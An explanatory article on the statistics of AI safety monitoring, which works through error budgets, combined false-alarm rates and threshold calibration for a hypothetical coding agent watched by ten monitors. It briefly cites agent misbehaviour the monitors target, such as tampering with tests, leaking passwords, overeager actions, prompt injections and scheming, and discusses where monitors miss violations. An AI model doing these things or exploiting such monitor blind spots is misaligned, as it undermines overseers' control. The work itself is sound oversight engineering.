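# Combining error guarantees across many AI safety monitors

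## How small error rates add up across monitors, checks and sessions

AI monitoring is the automatic checking of an AI system while it runs, in time to stop or report unwanted behaviour. Each monitor checks for one kind of behaviour. It examines the system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity and returns a score that rises with suspicion. When the score reaches a set threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, which blocks the action, pauses the work or sends it to a person for review. According to Bhavsar's *Production Guardrails for AI*, the score can come from pattern matching (enough for credit card numbers), trained classifiers or small language models that act as judges, and most working systems layer several of these. When several monitors run together over many actions and users, their individual error rates are a poor guide to how often the whole arrangement errs. Statisticians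 faced the same problem in clinical trials and genetics, and many of the remedies come from those fields.

A monitor's false alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when the behaviour is harmless, and its miss rate is the probability that it raises no alarm when there is a violation. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Both rates are hard to interpret without knowing what unit they are counted over. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for example, scores every step of a language model's solution to a maths problem but counts false alarms per whole solution. A monitor that errs on 1% of steps could err on a far larger share of solutions.

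### One day of alarms

An invented deployment makes the arithmetic concrete. A company runs a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands to complete programming tasks. One complete run on a task is a session. Each session contains 200 actions, and ten monitors check every action: one looks for leaked passwords, say, another for deleted files, another for tampering with tests. The company runs 5,000 sessions a day, of which five contain a real violation, and it wants to interrupt at most 1% of the harmless ones. Here is a day on which it just meets that target and catches four of the five violations:

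| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless sessions | 50 | 4,945 | 4,995 |
| Sessions with a violation | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 54 | 4,946 | 5,000 |

The false alarm rate is 50 in 4,995 harmless sessions, or 1%, and the miss rate is one in five. But 50 of the 54 alarms, or 93%, are false because harmless sessions outnumber violations by about a thousand to one.

In statistical terms, each alarm rejects a null hypothesis, here "this session is harmless". The usual measure of evidence against it is the p-value, a number between 0 and 1 that falls at or below any level *u* with probability at most *u* when the null hypothesis is true. If only 3 in 1,000 harmless sessions would score as high as the one at hand, its p-value is 0.003. Raising an alarm at every p-value of 0.01 or less therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Because "harmless" covers many sorts of session,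 *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines p-values so that this bound must hold under every distribution of data that the null hypothesis allows. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the session has a 1% chance of being harmless. In the table, 93% of the alarms from a rule with a 1% false alarm rate were on harmless sessions.

With many tests there is more than one way to count errors. Take any stated family of tests, and write *V* for the number of false alarms in it and *R* for the number of all alarms. Then

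$$\text{FWER}=P(V\ge 1),\qquad \text{PFER}=E[V],\qquad \text{FDR}=E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false alarm. The per-family error rate (PFER) is the expected number of false alarms, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of alarms that are false, counted as zero when there are no alarms. FDR ≤ FWER ≤ PFER always holds. The FDR can't exceed the FWER because the false share is at most 1 and is zero when there are no false alarms. The FWER can't exceed the PFER because the PFER includes every false alarm, while the FWER includes only whether at least one occurred.

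How much these three error rates differ depends on the family. For the 5,000 sessions in the day above, the PFER is about 50, the FWER is practically 1 and the FDR is around 93%. For the decisions within a single harmless session, every alarm is false, so the FDR and the FWER are equal.

### From 0.1% to 86%

Ten monitors and 200 actions make 2,000 decisions per session. Suppose that each decision has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. If the errors are independent, a harmless session passes all 2,000 checks with probability 0.999^2000, or about 0.135, and the system interrupts

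$$1-0.999^{2000}\approx 86\%$$

of harmless sessions. That is some 4,320 a day, against a target of 50. The formula is the textbook one. *Multiple significance tests*, a note for medical researchers, applies it to 20 independent tests at the 5% level and gets a 64% chance of at least one spurious result, with one expected on average.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, and for monitors that all examine the same session it is hard to believe. Without it, the individual rates no longer determine the combined rate, but they do confine it. Let $A_i$ be the event that decision $i$ gives a false alarm, with probability $p_i$. Then

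$$\max_i p_i\;\le\;P(A_1\cup\dots\cup A_m)\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\;\sum_i p_i\Big).$$

The left side holds because each particular alarm counts as "at least one alarm", so the probability of at least one is no smaller than the largest $p_i$. For the right side, let *V* again count the false alarms. The indicator of *V* ≥ 1 (1 if there is a false alarm and 0 otherwise) never exceeds *V*, so its expectation, which is the probability in the middle, is at most E[*V*]. Expectations add even when the alarms are dependent, so E[*V*] is the sum of the $p_i$. The cap is 1 because no probability exceeds 1.

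Neither bound can be tightened without more information about the dependence. To see why, suppose each harmless session draws a random number *U* uniformly between 0 and 1.

- If every decision *i* gives an alarm exactly when *U* is below $p_i$, the alarms are nested: no decision errs unless the most error-prone one does too. The combined rate is the largest single rate. Monitors come close to this when the same oddity fools them all, for instance a test file full of fake passwords.
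- If each decision has its own interval of length $p_i$, laid end to end, and gives an alarm when *U* lands there, no two alarms ever coincide and the rates simply add. When they add up to more than 1, wrap the intervals around a circle of circumference 1. They then cover every point, and every session gets an alarm. Specialised monitors lean this way, if each has its own kind of harmless session that confuses it.

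For the coding agent the bounds are 0.1% and 100%, which is not much help to anyone planning a review team. A few intermediate cases show what moves the figure:

| Dependence among the 2,000 decisions | Harmless sessions interrupted | Number per day |
|---|---|---|
| All err together | 0.1% | 5 |
| Monitors independent, but each repeats one verdict all session | 1.0% | 50 |
| Ten copies of one monitor, actions independent | 18% | 906 |
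| All independent | 86% | 4,320 |
| Alarms spread as evenly as possible | 100% | 4,995 |

Every row has the same per-decision rate and the same PFER, an average of two false alarms per harmless session if sessions continued after their first alarm. In the top row, one session in a thousand sets off all 2,000 alarms, while in the bottom row every session sets off exactly two.

*Data Gluttony* (2025) simulates the same effect. It compares seven treatments with controls at the 5% level, once with highly correlated tests and once with a separate control group for each treatment, which makes the tests independent. The expected number of errors is 0.35 in both designs. The correlated design has the lower FWER, but its errors cluster. Whether clustering is good or bad depends on what happens after each alarm. If the first alarm stops a user's session, nine more do that user no further harm, but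 they add work for a reviewer who has to open all ten.

Independence is harder to justify than it looks, even for two detectors. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, considered running two statistical detectors in parallel on one safety classifier, but had no proof that they satisfied a condition under which the independence formula would be safe. Summing the error rates is safe without any such condition.

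The figure of 2,000 combines two sources of multiplicity, because several monitors judge the same action and the same monitors judge again after the next action. The 5,000 sessions a day add a third. Keeping the three separate is useful because the dependence is different in each.

### Several monitors at one moment

Bhavsar warns in *Implementing AI Guardrails* that five chained guards, each with 90% accuracy, will block 41% of legitimate traffic (1 − 0.9^5). Chaining guards does tend to block more legitimate traffic, but the 41% figure assumes that each guard wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate requests and that the guards err independently, and 90% accuracy doesn't imply either.

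Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. On a test set that is half harmless and half harmful, 90% accuracy means only that the false alarm rate and the miss rate sum to 20%. A guard with that accuracy could have no false alarms and miss a fifth of violations, or catch every violation and block a fifth of harmless requests. Five guards of the first kind would block no harmless requests, while five of the second kind would block 67% of them if the guards err independently, and up to 100% if their false alarms never overlap. Accuracy does pin down the false alarm rate when violations are very rare in the test data. With five violations in 5,000 cases, a 90% accurate guard has a false alarm rate within a tenth of a percentage point of 10%. But a guard that never raises an alarm would be 99.9% accurate on the same data, so accuracy would be a poor criterion for choosing guards.

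Even if each of the five guards has a 10% false alarm rate, the 41% figure also assumes that their errors are independent. Without that assumption, by the bounds above, the five together may block anywhere from 10% to 50% of legitimate requests. To find the real figure, a team has to run all five guards on the same harmless requests and count those that at least one guard blocks.

### Repeated checks within a session

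The count of 2,000 assumes that each action is judged separately, but many monitors instead reread the whole session after each action and score all the evidence so far. The overall chance of error still grows with repeated checks, though more slowly than if the checks were independent, because successive scores share most of their data.

In 1969, Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe calculated how fast the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated testing. As Sanborn and Hills describe the setting in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, an experimenter tests whether the mean of normally distributed data with known variance is zero. The data arrive in equal batches. After each batch, the experimenter tests all the data so far at the 5% level, and stops at the first significant result. The mean really is zero, so any significant result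 is a false alarm. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the same figures and extends them to 1,000 looks. The right-hand column shows the values from the independence formula for comparison.

| Looks at the 5% level | False alarm probability, accumulating data | Same number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
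| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | nearly 100% |

The growth is slow because each look reuses the data from earlier looks. The test statistic after *n* batches is the running sum divided by its standard deviation, and its correlation with the statistic after a larger number *m* of batches is $\sqrt{n/m}$. This correlation is 0.71 between the first and second looks and 0.95 between the ninth and tenth, so the tenth look adds little new information. Roughly, each doubling of the data adds a new chance of error, rather than each look. But with unlimited looks the false alarm probability is still 1, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the statistic's highest peaks keep rising, very slowly and without limit, and eventually cross any fixed threshold.

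Simulations agree with the old table of false-positive rates for repeated looks. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), 100 unadjusted looks at a simulated school trial with no real effect gave a false positive in 37.6% of 20,000 runs, and the first ten looks alone gave 19.5%. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives 19% for ten looks. These figures are still sometimes misquoted. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, gives a false-positive rate of about 19% for five interim analyses, but that is the rate for ten, and the rate for five is 14%. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts that McPherson explained the ten-look case to clinicians in a two-page note in 1974.

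If a monitor for the coding agent behaved like this test and rescored the session after each of its 200 actions, always at the 5% level, it would give a false alarm in between 37% and 53% of harmless sessions. Real scores are not normal sums, so this range is only approximate, though Pocock reports broadly similar results for other kinds of data. Leong had this problem with an early version of a detector that examined a sliding window of recent scores. Its guarantee covered each window separately, so the chance of at least one false alarm over a long run exceeded the stated level. Anytime-valid methods are designed to prevent this increase by keeping their error guarantee however often one looks.

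### Many sessions

Even a system that holds its false alarm rate to 1% per session will raise about 50 false alarms a day over 5,000 harmless sessions, and the chance of a day without any is effectively zero. These alarms are expected and don't mean the system has failed. A 1% error rate therefore needs to be reported with the family of decisions it covers, such as one session or a full day of sessions. If the company can tolerate 50 interruptions a day, the family-wise error rate (FWER) over all of a day's sessions, which is the chance of at least one false alarm that day, is the wrong rate to limit to 1%.

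Across sessions, it also becomes easy to confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false, because people call both the "false positive rate". Bhavsar defines the false positive rate as the share of blocked requests that were actually acceptable, and recommends keeping it below 2%. For the coding agent, a 2% false alarm rate would allow about 100 false alarms a day. If instead 2% of alarms were false and all five daily violations were caught, there would be one false alarm in ten days, nearly a thousand times fewer.

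*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors fell on safe runs, and likewise calls this a high false-positive rate. How bad it is depends on how common violations were. If the coding agent's monitor caught every violation and half of its alarms were false, there would be five false alarms a day. That is a false alarm rate of 0.1% per session, far below the target. On a test set where half the runs are unsafe and the monitor catches 90% of them, the same share of false alarms would mean alarms on 90% of the safe runs.

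## Choosing which errors to limit and setting the budget

An error budget is a written limit on how often a set of monitors may be wrong. To write one, a team has to decide what an alarm does, what unit to count errors in, whether to guarantee the false alarm rate or the miss rate, and which criterion (FWER, PFER or FDR) fits. It helps to decide in that order, because how serious a false alarm is depends mostly on what happens after it.

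### What an alarm does

An alarm does not have to interrupt the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it may work freely. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission, and manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of them. The reviewing agent denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

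Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. A classifier blocks risky actions, the model usually looks for another route, and the tool returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block. This isn't a false alarm rate, since some of the blocks are presumably justified. Anthropic says the blocks don't slow legitimate work, which would be hard to believe if each one left a user waiting for a reviewer. For the coding agent, we assume the more disruptive case, in which every alarm pauses the session until a person has looked at it.

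Whether an alarm is worth a pause depends on how likely it is to be right. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want an automated code reviewer to report a problem only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}\;>\;C_{\text{checking}}+P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

On the coding agent's sample day, four alarms were real and 50 were false, so *P*(correct) was 4/54 and each caught violation took an average of 13.5 checks and 12.5 needless pauses. That is well worth it to catch a leaked production password, but far too much to catch a badly named file. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that their reviewer would find somewhat fewer problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. For automated checks on a model's code during training,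 they recommend finding more problems even if that means more false alarms.

### The unit

The alarm rate per action gives the reviewer's workload when each alarm sends one action to a reviewer, but the rate per session matters when an alarm pauses the whole session. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can catch an agent leaking information. With a threshold chosen to flag 5% of harmless calls, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. This is only slightly below the 69% expected if flags were independent, because flags tended to cluster in the same episodes. The paper therefore sets the threshold for halting per episode, and allows at most one halt in twenty episodes in which the agent refused to leak.

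The coding agent's 1% budget covers a whole session, so a false alarm from any of the ten monitors at any of the 200 actions counts against it. Real sessions vary in length, and an average across them can hide a higher rate of false alarms in the long ones. If false alarms occur at a steady rate per action, a 1% chance of at least one in 200 actions becomes nearly 10% in 2,000. A company with many long sessions may want a separate limit for them.

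### False alarms or misses

A team can set a monitor's threshold to limit either false alarms or misses, but must then accept the resulting rate of the other error. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* calibrated its thresholds to limit misses. The miss rate stayed at the chosen level, but strict limits led to high false alarm rates.

The choice of which errors to limit often depends on which labelled data are available. A guarantee on false alarms needs labelled harmless sessions, and a guarantee on misses needs labelled violations, which are a thousand times rarer in this deployment. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum number of harmless sessions for one calibration method. To guarantee with confidence 1 − δ that the false alarm rate is at most α, the method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) of them, which is 299 for a 1% rate and 95% confidence. With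 fewer, it never raises an alarm, so it meets the guarantee but misses every violation. A false alarm rate is therefore not very informative without the miss rate.

### Three criteria on the same deployment

We can use a rough model to estimate how many violations the monitors miss under each criterion. Suppose that each monitor's highest score in a harmless session follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a violation of the kind it checks for raises the mean to 3.93. With a threshold of 3.09, each monitor falsely flags 0.1% of harmless sessions and misses 20% of the violations it checks for. Together, the ten monitors catch four of the five daily violations and, if their false alarms never overlap, interrupt 1% of harmless sessions. The other two rows use higher thresholds.

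| Limit | Harmless sessions interrupted | False alarms per day | Violations caught per day | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWER: 5% chance of any false alarm in a day | 0.001% | 0.05 | 1.0 | 5% |
| FDR: about half of alarms false | 0.05% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 50% |
| PFER: 50 false alarms a day | 1% | 50 | 4.0 | 93% |

The daily FWER limit looks the safest but catches the fewest violations. Spreading a 5% daily chance of any false alarm over 5,000 sessions leaves a 0.001% chance for each session. The company would see a false alarm about once in 20 days and would miss four violations out of five. Calibrating to a 0.001% rate would also require about 300,000 labelled harmless sessions, or two months of traffic, according to the formula from Sadhuka and colleagues. A limit this strict makes sense only if a single false alarm is serious, for instance because it shuts the agent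 down for every customer.

The PFER suits burdens that add up, such as time spent on reviews, but it is an average. If sessions are independent and false alarms average 50 a day, there will be more than 67 on about one day in a hundred. A software update that causes errors in several monitors at once could produce hundreds. A team with only enough reviewers to handle 50 false alarms a day will regularly fall behind.

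The FDR is the expected share of a reviewer's alarms that are false, but it is awkward as a fixed limit when violations are this rare. It equals the FWER on a day with no violations, but the same limit allows many more false alarms on a day with many violations. The FDR is more useful for deciding which alarms in a queue to investigate.

The FWER is the natural criterion within one session because only the first alarm affects the user. The 1% target is therefore a FWER for each harmless session, and over a day it amounts to the PFER limit in the table.

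The ten monitors share one error budget because a user whose session stops loses the same time whichever monitor stopped it. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues against correcting for multiple tests automatically. It holds that a joint claim, such as "nothing is wrong with this session", needs a correction, but separate claims about separate behaviours don't. That is a reasonable point about the evidence behind each alarm, but the monitors share the budget even if nobody makes the joint claim.

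### Why most alarms are false

The 93% in the last row of the table follows from Bayes' theorem, which combines the error rates with how common violations are:

$$P(\text{violation}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.001\times 0.8}{0.001\times 0.8+0.999\times 0.01}\approx 7.4\%.$$

People tend to overlook the base rate, here 0.001. The classical treatment for security monitoring is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate, the share would fall only to 58%. But at 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real at best.

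For the coding agent too, the false alarm rate has the larger effect on the share of alarms that are real. Catching all five violations instead of four would raise that share from 7.4% to 9%. Halving the false alarm rate while still catching four would raise it to 14%.

Axelsson suspected that security staff would learn to ignore such alarms, but he found no experiments on intrusion detection and relied on research on power stations and paper mills. Anthropic has since tested something similar in a study of 1,053 paid testers. One permission prompt in each coding session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code and may have cared less than they would at work, but that doesn't easily explain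 the decline. If the coding agent's reviewers dismissed half of the real alarms, the company would stop two violations a day instead of four, and the monitors' own miss rate would not change.

Raising the threshold may not separate false alarms from true ones as well as the normal model implies. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* found that true and false alarms often had similar scores, so a higher threshold would remove some of both.

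Because violations are rare, the absence of an alarm also looks more informative than it is. On the sample day, 99.98% of the sessions without an alarm were harmless, but so were 99.9% of all sessions. To judge what the monitors miss, a team has to look at the sessions that do contain a violation and measure how many raised no alarm.

### Limiting misses by reversing the null hypothesis

So far, the null hypothesis has been "this session is harmless". Suppose instead that it is "this session contains at least one violation", and that the system clears a session only if every monitor clears it. The error to limit is then a miss, which means clearing a session that contains a violation.

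Let each monitor clear a session containing its own kind of violation with probability at most *b*. Take any session with a violation, and call its kind *j*. Then

$$P(\text{all monitors clear it})\;\le\;P(\text{monitor } j \text{ clears it})\;\le\;b.$$

The first inequality holds because monitor *j* must be among those that clear the session. The proof doesn't assume that the monitors are independent, and the bound needs no correction for the number of monitors. False alarm rates can add up because one mistaken monitor is enough to stop a harmless session, whereas a miss requires every monitor to clear the session, including the one designed for that violation.

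Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980), an early version of Berger's 1982 journal article, proposed it for inspecting products. In its example, upholstery fabric must meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. The inspector tests each property at level *a* and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. The method doesn't need a joint model of the nine measurements, which would be very hard to build realistically. Berger also showed that under mild conditions the overall error can come arbitrarily close to *a*, so the bound isn't needlessly loose. The worst case is a fabric that only just fails one standard and easily passes the rest. For the coding agent, that would be a borderline violation in an otherwise clean session. Similarly, under draft guidance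 from the US drug regulator, the FDA, a drug that must show a benefit on all of its primary measures needs no correction for having several.

Lowering the miss rate raises the false alarm rate. Saikali and Berger (1998), in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, warn that intersection-union tests often have poor power, which here means a poor chance of clearing a harmless session. In the normal model, cutting each monitor's miss rate from 20% to 5% requires a threshold of 2.29, which raises each monitor's false alarm rate to 1.1%. The ten monitors together may then interrupt 11% of harmless sessions, or about 550 a day.

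The bound also depends on a valid miss rate for each kind of violation, not an average over kinds. The reviewing agent that Trębacz and colleagues tested denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections (attacks hidden in material that an agent reads), but only 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent was overeager. A guarantee that covers both kinds has to use the worse miss rate, about 10%. The tests used synthetic cases because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous ones, but the resulting rate holds only for violations that resemble the test cases. Anthropic gives the same warning about its classifier's 7% miss rate on attacks built by the safety company Apollo Research.

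Real violations are slow to collect. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 examples of each kind of violation, by the earlier formula for the smallest calibration set. If the company had five violations a day, spread evenly over ten kinds, it would need about four months to collect that many, even if it found every one. In practice it would mostly find those its monitors already catch, so it would underestimate the miss rate.

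The argument doesn't cover harms that have no monitor. *Hodoscope* (2026) is an attempt to find such harms without listing them in advance. It picks out behaviours that are much more common in one group of agent runs than in others and shows them to a person. This can reveal the need for another monitor, but it doesn't give a miss rate for behaviour nobody has yet identified.

### The written budget

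For the coding agent, the budget could read as follows. The unit is one session, and any alarm that pauses a harmless session counts as a false alarm. The company guarantees that the system interrupts at most 1% of harmless sessions. It measures each monitor's miss rate on test violations and reports it beside the false alarm rate, without guaranteeing it. The 1% divides by severity:

| Severity | Examples | Monitors | Limit per harmless session | False alarms per day |
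|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Leaked passwords, deleted files | 4 | 0.5% | 25 |
| Moderate | Tampering with tests | 6 | 0.3% | 15 |
| Reserve | Monitors added later | 0 | 0.2% | 10 |
| Total | | 10 | 1% | 50 |

The limits add up to 1% regardless of how the monitors' errors depend on one another. Dividing each row equally among its monitors, one of several ways to split it, gives each severe monitor 0.125% and each moderate one 0.05%. In the normal model, their miss rates are 18% and 26%. With 0.1% each, each of the ten would miss 20%, so keeping a reserve and giving more attention to severe harms raises the miss rate only for the moderate monitors.

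The reserve is still worth having. Without it, adding an eleventh monitor would either exceed the 1% guarantee or force the team to tighten the error limits on the existing ten. At the moderate rate, the 0.2% reserve is enough for four new monitors.

Severity can also determine who reviews an alarm. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and graded what it found by severity. About 1,000 conversations, roughly seven a day, reached moderate severity and went to human reviewers. Many came from deliberate tests. None reached the highest level, which could mean either that no scheming occurred or that the monitoring missed it.

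An alarm that shuts the agent down for everyone needs a separate error budget, counted over time instead of per session. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) sets such a limit by dividing the tolerated error by the expected monitoring time. If the company accepts a 5% chance of a false shutdown over a year, the daily budget is 5%/365, or about 0.014%.

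## Calibrating one monitor over a whole session

Suppose the error budget allows a monitor to interrupt at most 0.1% of harmless sessions. To set the threshold, the team runs the monitor on a calibration set of past sessions that people have labelled and looks at how high the harmless ones score. Pooling the scores of all actions in the harmless sessions and picking the level that only 0.1% of them exceed would limit false alarms per action, not per session. A harmless session of 200 actions could then have up to a 20% chance of being interrupted. Scoring more actions wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of the per-action rate more precise.

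Dividing the 0.1% by 200 and calibrating each action at 0.0005% would be safe. But this is stricter than necessary when high scores cluster in the same sessions, and it only works if the team knows the maximum session length in advance.

There is a better remedy. A monitor with a fixed threshold *c* raises an alarm somewhere in a session exactly when the session's highest score exceeds *c*. If $S_t$ is the score after action *t* and *T* is the number of actions, then

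$$P(S_t>c \text{ for some } t\le T)=P\Big(\max_{t\le T}S_t>c\Big).$$

The team therefore needs only the highest score from each harmless calibration session, and sets the threshold from those maxima. This turns 200 dependent checks into one test. The scores within a session can depend on one another in any way, and sessions can vary in length, because the maximum already reflects both. In use, the monitor raises its alarm at the first action whose score exceeds the threshold, without waiting for the session to end. The calibration sessions, however, have to run to the end, because if an earlier monitor cut some of them short, their maxima may be too low, which would make the threshold too low.

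Some recent agent monitors work this way. *DreamGuard* (2026) sets one threshold for holding an agent's action and another for blocking it, both from the maximum score in each safe calibration session, with a stricter false alarm limit for blocking. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors robots, uses a variation for scores that drift during a session. It finds the average score at each step from some of its calibration runs, then records each remaining run's largest scaled deviation from that average. The resulting threshold changes from step to step, but each remaining run still contributes one number.

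### Three procedures for setting the threshold

Because the 99.9th percentile of the calibration maxima is only an estimate, a threshold set there will sometimes be too low. Three procedures add a safety margin.

**Conformal risk control** comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. Let *n* be the number of harmless calibration sessions, *a* the permitted false alarm rate and $\hat R(c)$ the share of calibration maxima above *c*. The team chooses the lowest threshold *c* for which

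$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(c)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le a.$$

If *k* maxima lie above *c*, the left side is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). This is the false alarm rate the team would see if it added the next session to the calibration set and that session set off an alarm. Keeping this rate within the limit is enough if harmless sessions are exchangeable, meaning equally likely in any order. The new session's maximum is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places when ranked with the other *n*. The session sets off an alarm only if its maximum is among the top *k* + 1, which has probability at most (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With a limit of 0.1%, no threshold qualifies unless there are at least 999 calibration sessions. With exactly 999, *k* must be zero, so the threshold is the largest maximum.

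**An upper confidence bound** gives a stronger guarantee. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, calculate for each threshold a limit that the true error rate stays below with probability at least 1 − *d*. They then choose the least strict threshold for which this limit, and the limit at every stricter threshold, is below *a*. Much depends on the formula for the limit. The simplest one, Hoeffding's inequality, adds

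$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/d)}{2n}}$$

to the observed rate. For 2,995 sessions and *d* = 5%, that is 2.2 percentage points, over twenty times the whole 0.1% allowance. The team would need about 1.5 million harmless sessions before any threshold passed. When each session either has a false alarm or doesn't, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound instead, which needs only 2,995.

**The "probably approximately correct" (PAC) threshold** is part of E-valuator, the calibration method of Sadhuka and colleagues. Sort the maxima from smallest to largest and take number

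$$k=\min\{\,j: P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,1-a)\ge j)\le d\,\},$$

where Bin(*n*, 1 − *a*) is the number of successes in *n* independent trials that each succeed with probability 1 − *a*. Let *q* be the lowest threshold that would really keep the false alarm rate to *a*. The chosen threshold is below *q* only if at least *k* of the *n* calibration maxima are below *q*. Each is below it with probability at most 1 − *a*, so the probability that *k* or more are is at most *d*.

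For false alarms, the PAC threshold and the upper confidence bound with the exact binomial formula are the same procedure, so both allow the same number of calibration maxima above the threshold. With 10,000 sessions, *a* = 0.1% and *d* = 5%, that number is four. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which is popular because it also handles errors of varying size, allows only three.

### On average, or for most calibration sets

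Conformal risk control guarantees that the false alarm rate stays within the limit only on average over the calibration sets the team might have collected, while the PAC threshold guarantees this for all but a share *d* of those sets. The table shows the difference for a limit of 0.1% and *d* = 5%, assuming that sessions are independent and no two maxima are equal.

| Harmless sessions | Method | Alarm above | Average false alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 0.1% |
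|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | Conformal | Largest maximum | 0.100% | 37% |
| 999 | PAC | Never | 0% | 0% |
| 2,995 | Conformal | 2nd largest | 0.067% | 20% |
| 2,995 | PAC | Largest | 0.033% | 5% |
| 10,000 | Conformal | 10th largest | 0.100% | 46% |
| 10,000 | PAC | 5th largest | 0.050% | 3% |
| 100,000 | Conformal | 100th largest | 0.100% | 49% |
| 100,000 | PAC | 84th largest | 0.084% | 5% |

So a team that uses conformal risk control with 10,000 sessions has a nearly even chance of choosing a threshold that breaks its limit, though usually not by much. The same thing appears in experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues, who limited the average share of missed pixels in images of gut polyps to 10% and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The mean was 9.87%, within the limit, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded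 10%. Some of that spread comes from the limited number of test images.

With the stronger guarantee, the monitor catches fewer violations. In the normal model used for the error budget, a monitor with a 0.1% false alarm rate misses 20% of violations. With 2,995 calibration sessions, the PAC threshold has an average false alarm rate of 0.033%, and at that rate the monitor would miss 30%. The gap narrows as the calibration set grows.

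The better guarantee depends on how often the team recalibrates. A company that sets a threshold once and keeps it for a year relies on a single calibration set, so it should probably prefer the PAC guarantee. If a company instead recalibrates every week on fresh sessions, its long-run false alarm rate will be close to the average, and conformal risk control is a reasonable choice. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) calibrate an agent monitor on successful runs to a 10% false alarm limit, which they note holds only in expectation.

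A PAC threshold also limits the average false alarm rate, but only to *a* + *d*, which is 5.1% when *a* is 0.1% and *d* is 5%. The true average is far lower, as the table shows, but to guarantee an average of at most 0.1% this way, *a* and *d* must add up to at most 0.1%. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues set *a* to nine tenths of the limit and *d* to one tenth. For the coding agent, that split would require 10,230 harmless sessions, compared with 999 for conformal risk control.

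The PAC guarantee also requires independent sessions for its binomial calculation, while conformal risk control requires only exchangeable ones, as Gao points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of probes used as alarms. Thousands of sessions from a handful of users on the same few projects aren't independent, and they contain less information than the same number of independent sessions would.

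### How many harmless sessions

The earlier rule for the minimum number of harmless sessions, $n\ge\log d/\log(1-a)$, follows from the strictest finite threshold that the PAC procedure can choose, the largest calibration maximum. That threshold is too low only if all *n* maxima fall below *q*. The probability of this is at most $(1-a)^n$, which must be no more than *d*. At *a* = 0.1% and *d* = 5%, the team needs 2,995 harmless sessions. (The main text of Sadhuka and colleagues states the inequality correctly, but their appendix reverses it.) Stricter limits require more sessions. In the coding agent's budget, each severe monitor may interrupt 0.125% of harmless sessions, which requires 2,396 harmless sessions for calibration, while a moderate monitor with a limit of 0.05% requires 5,990. All ten monitors can use the same sessions, but each of the ten calibrations has its own chance of failing.

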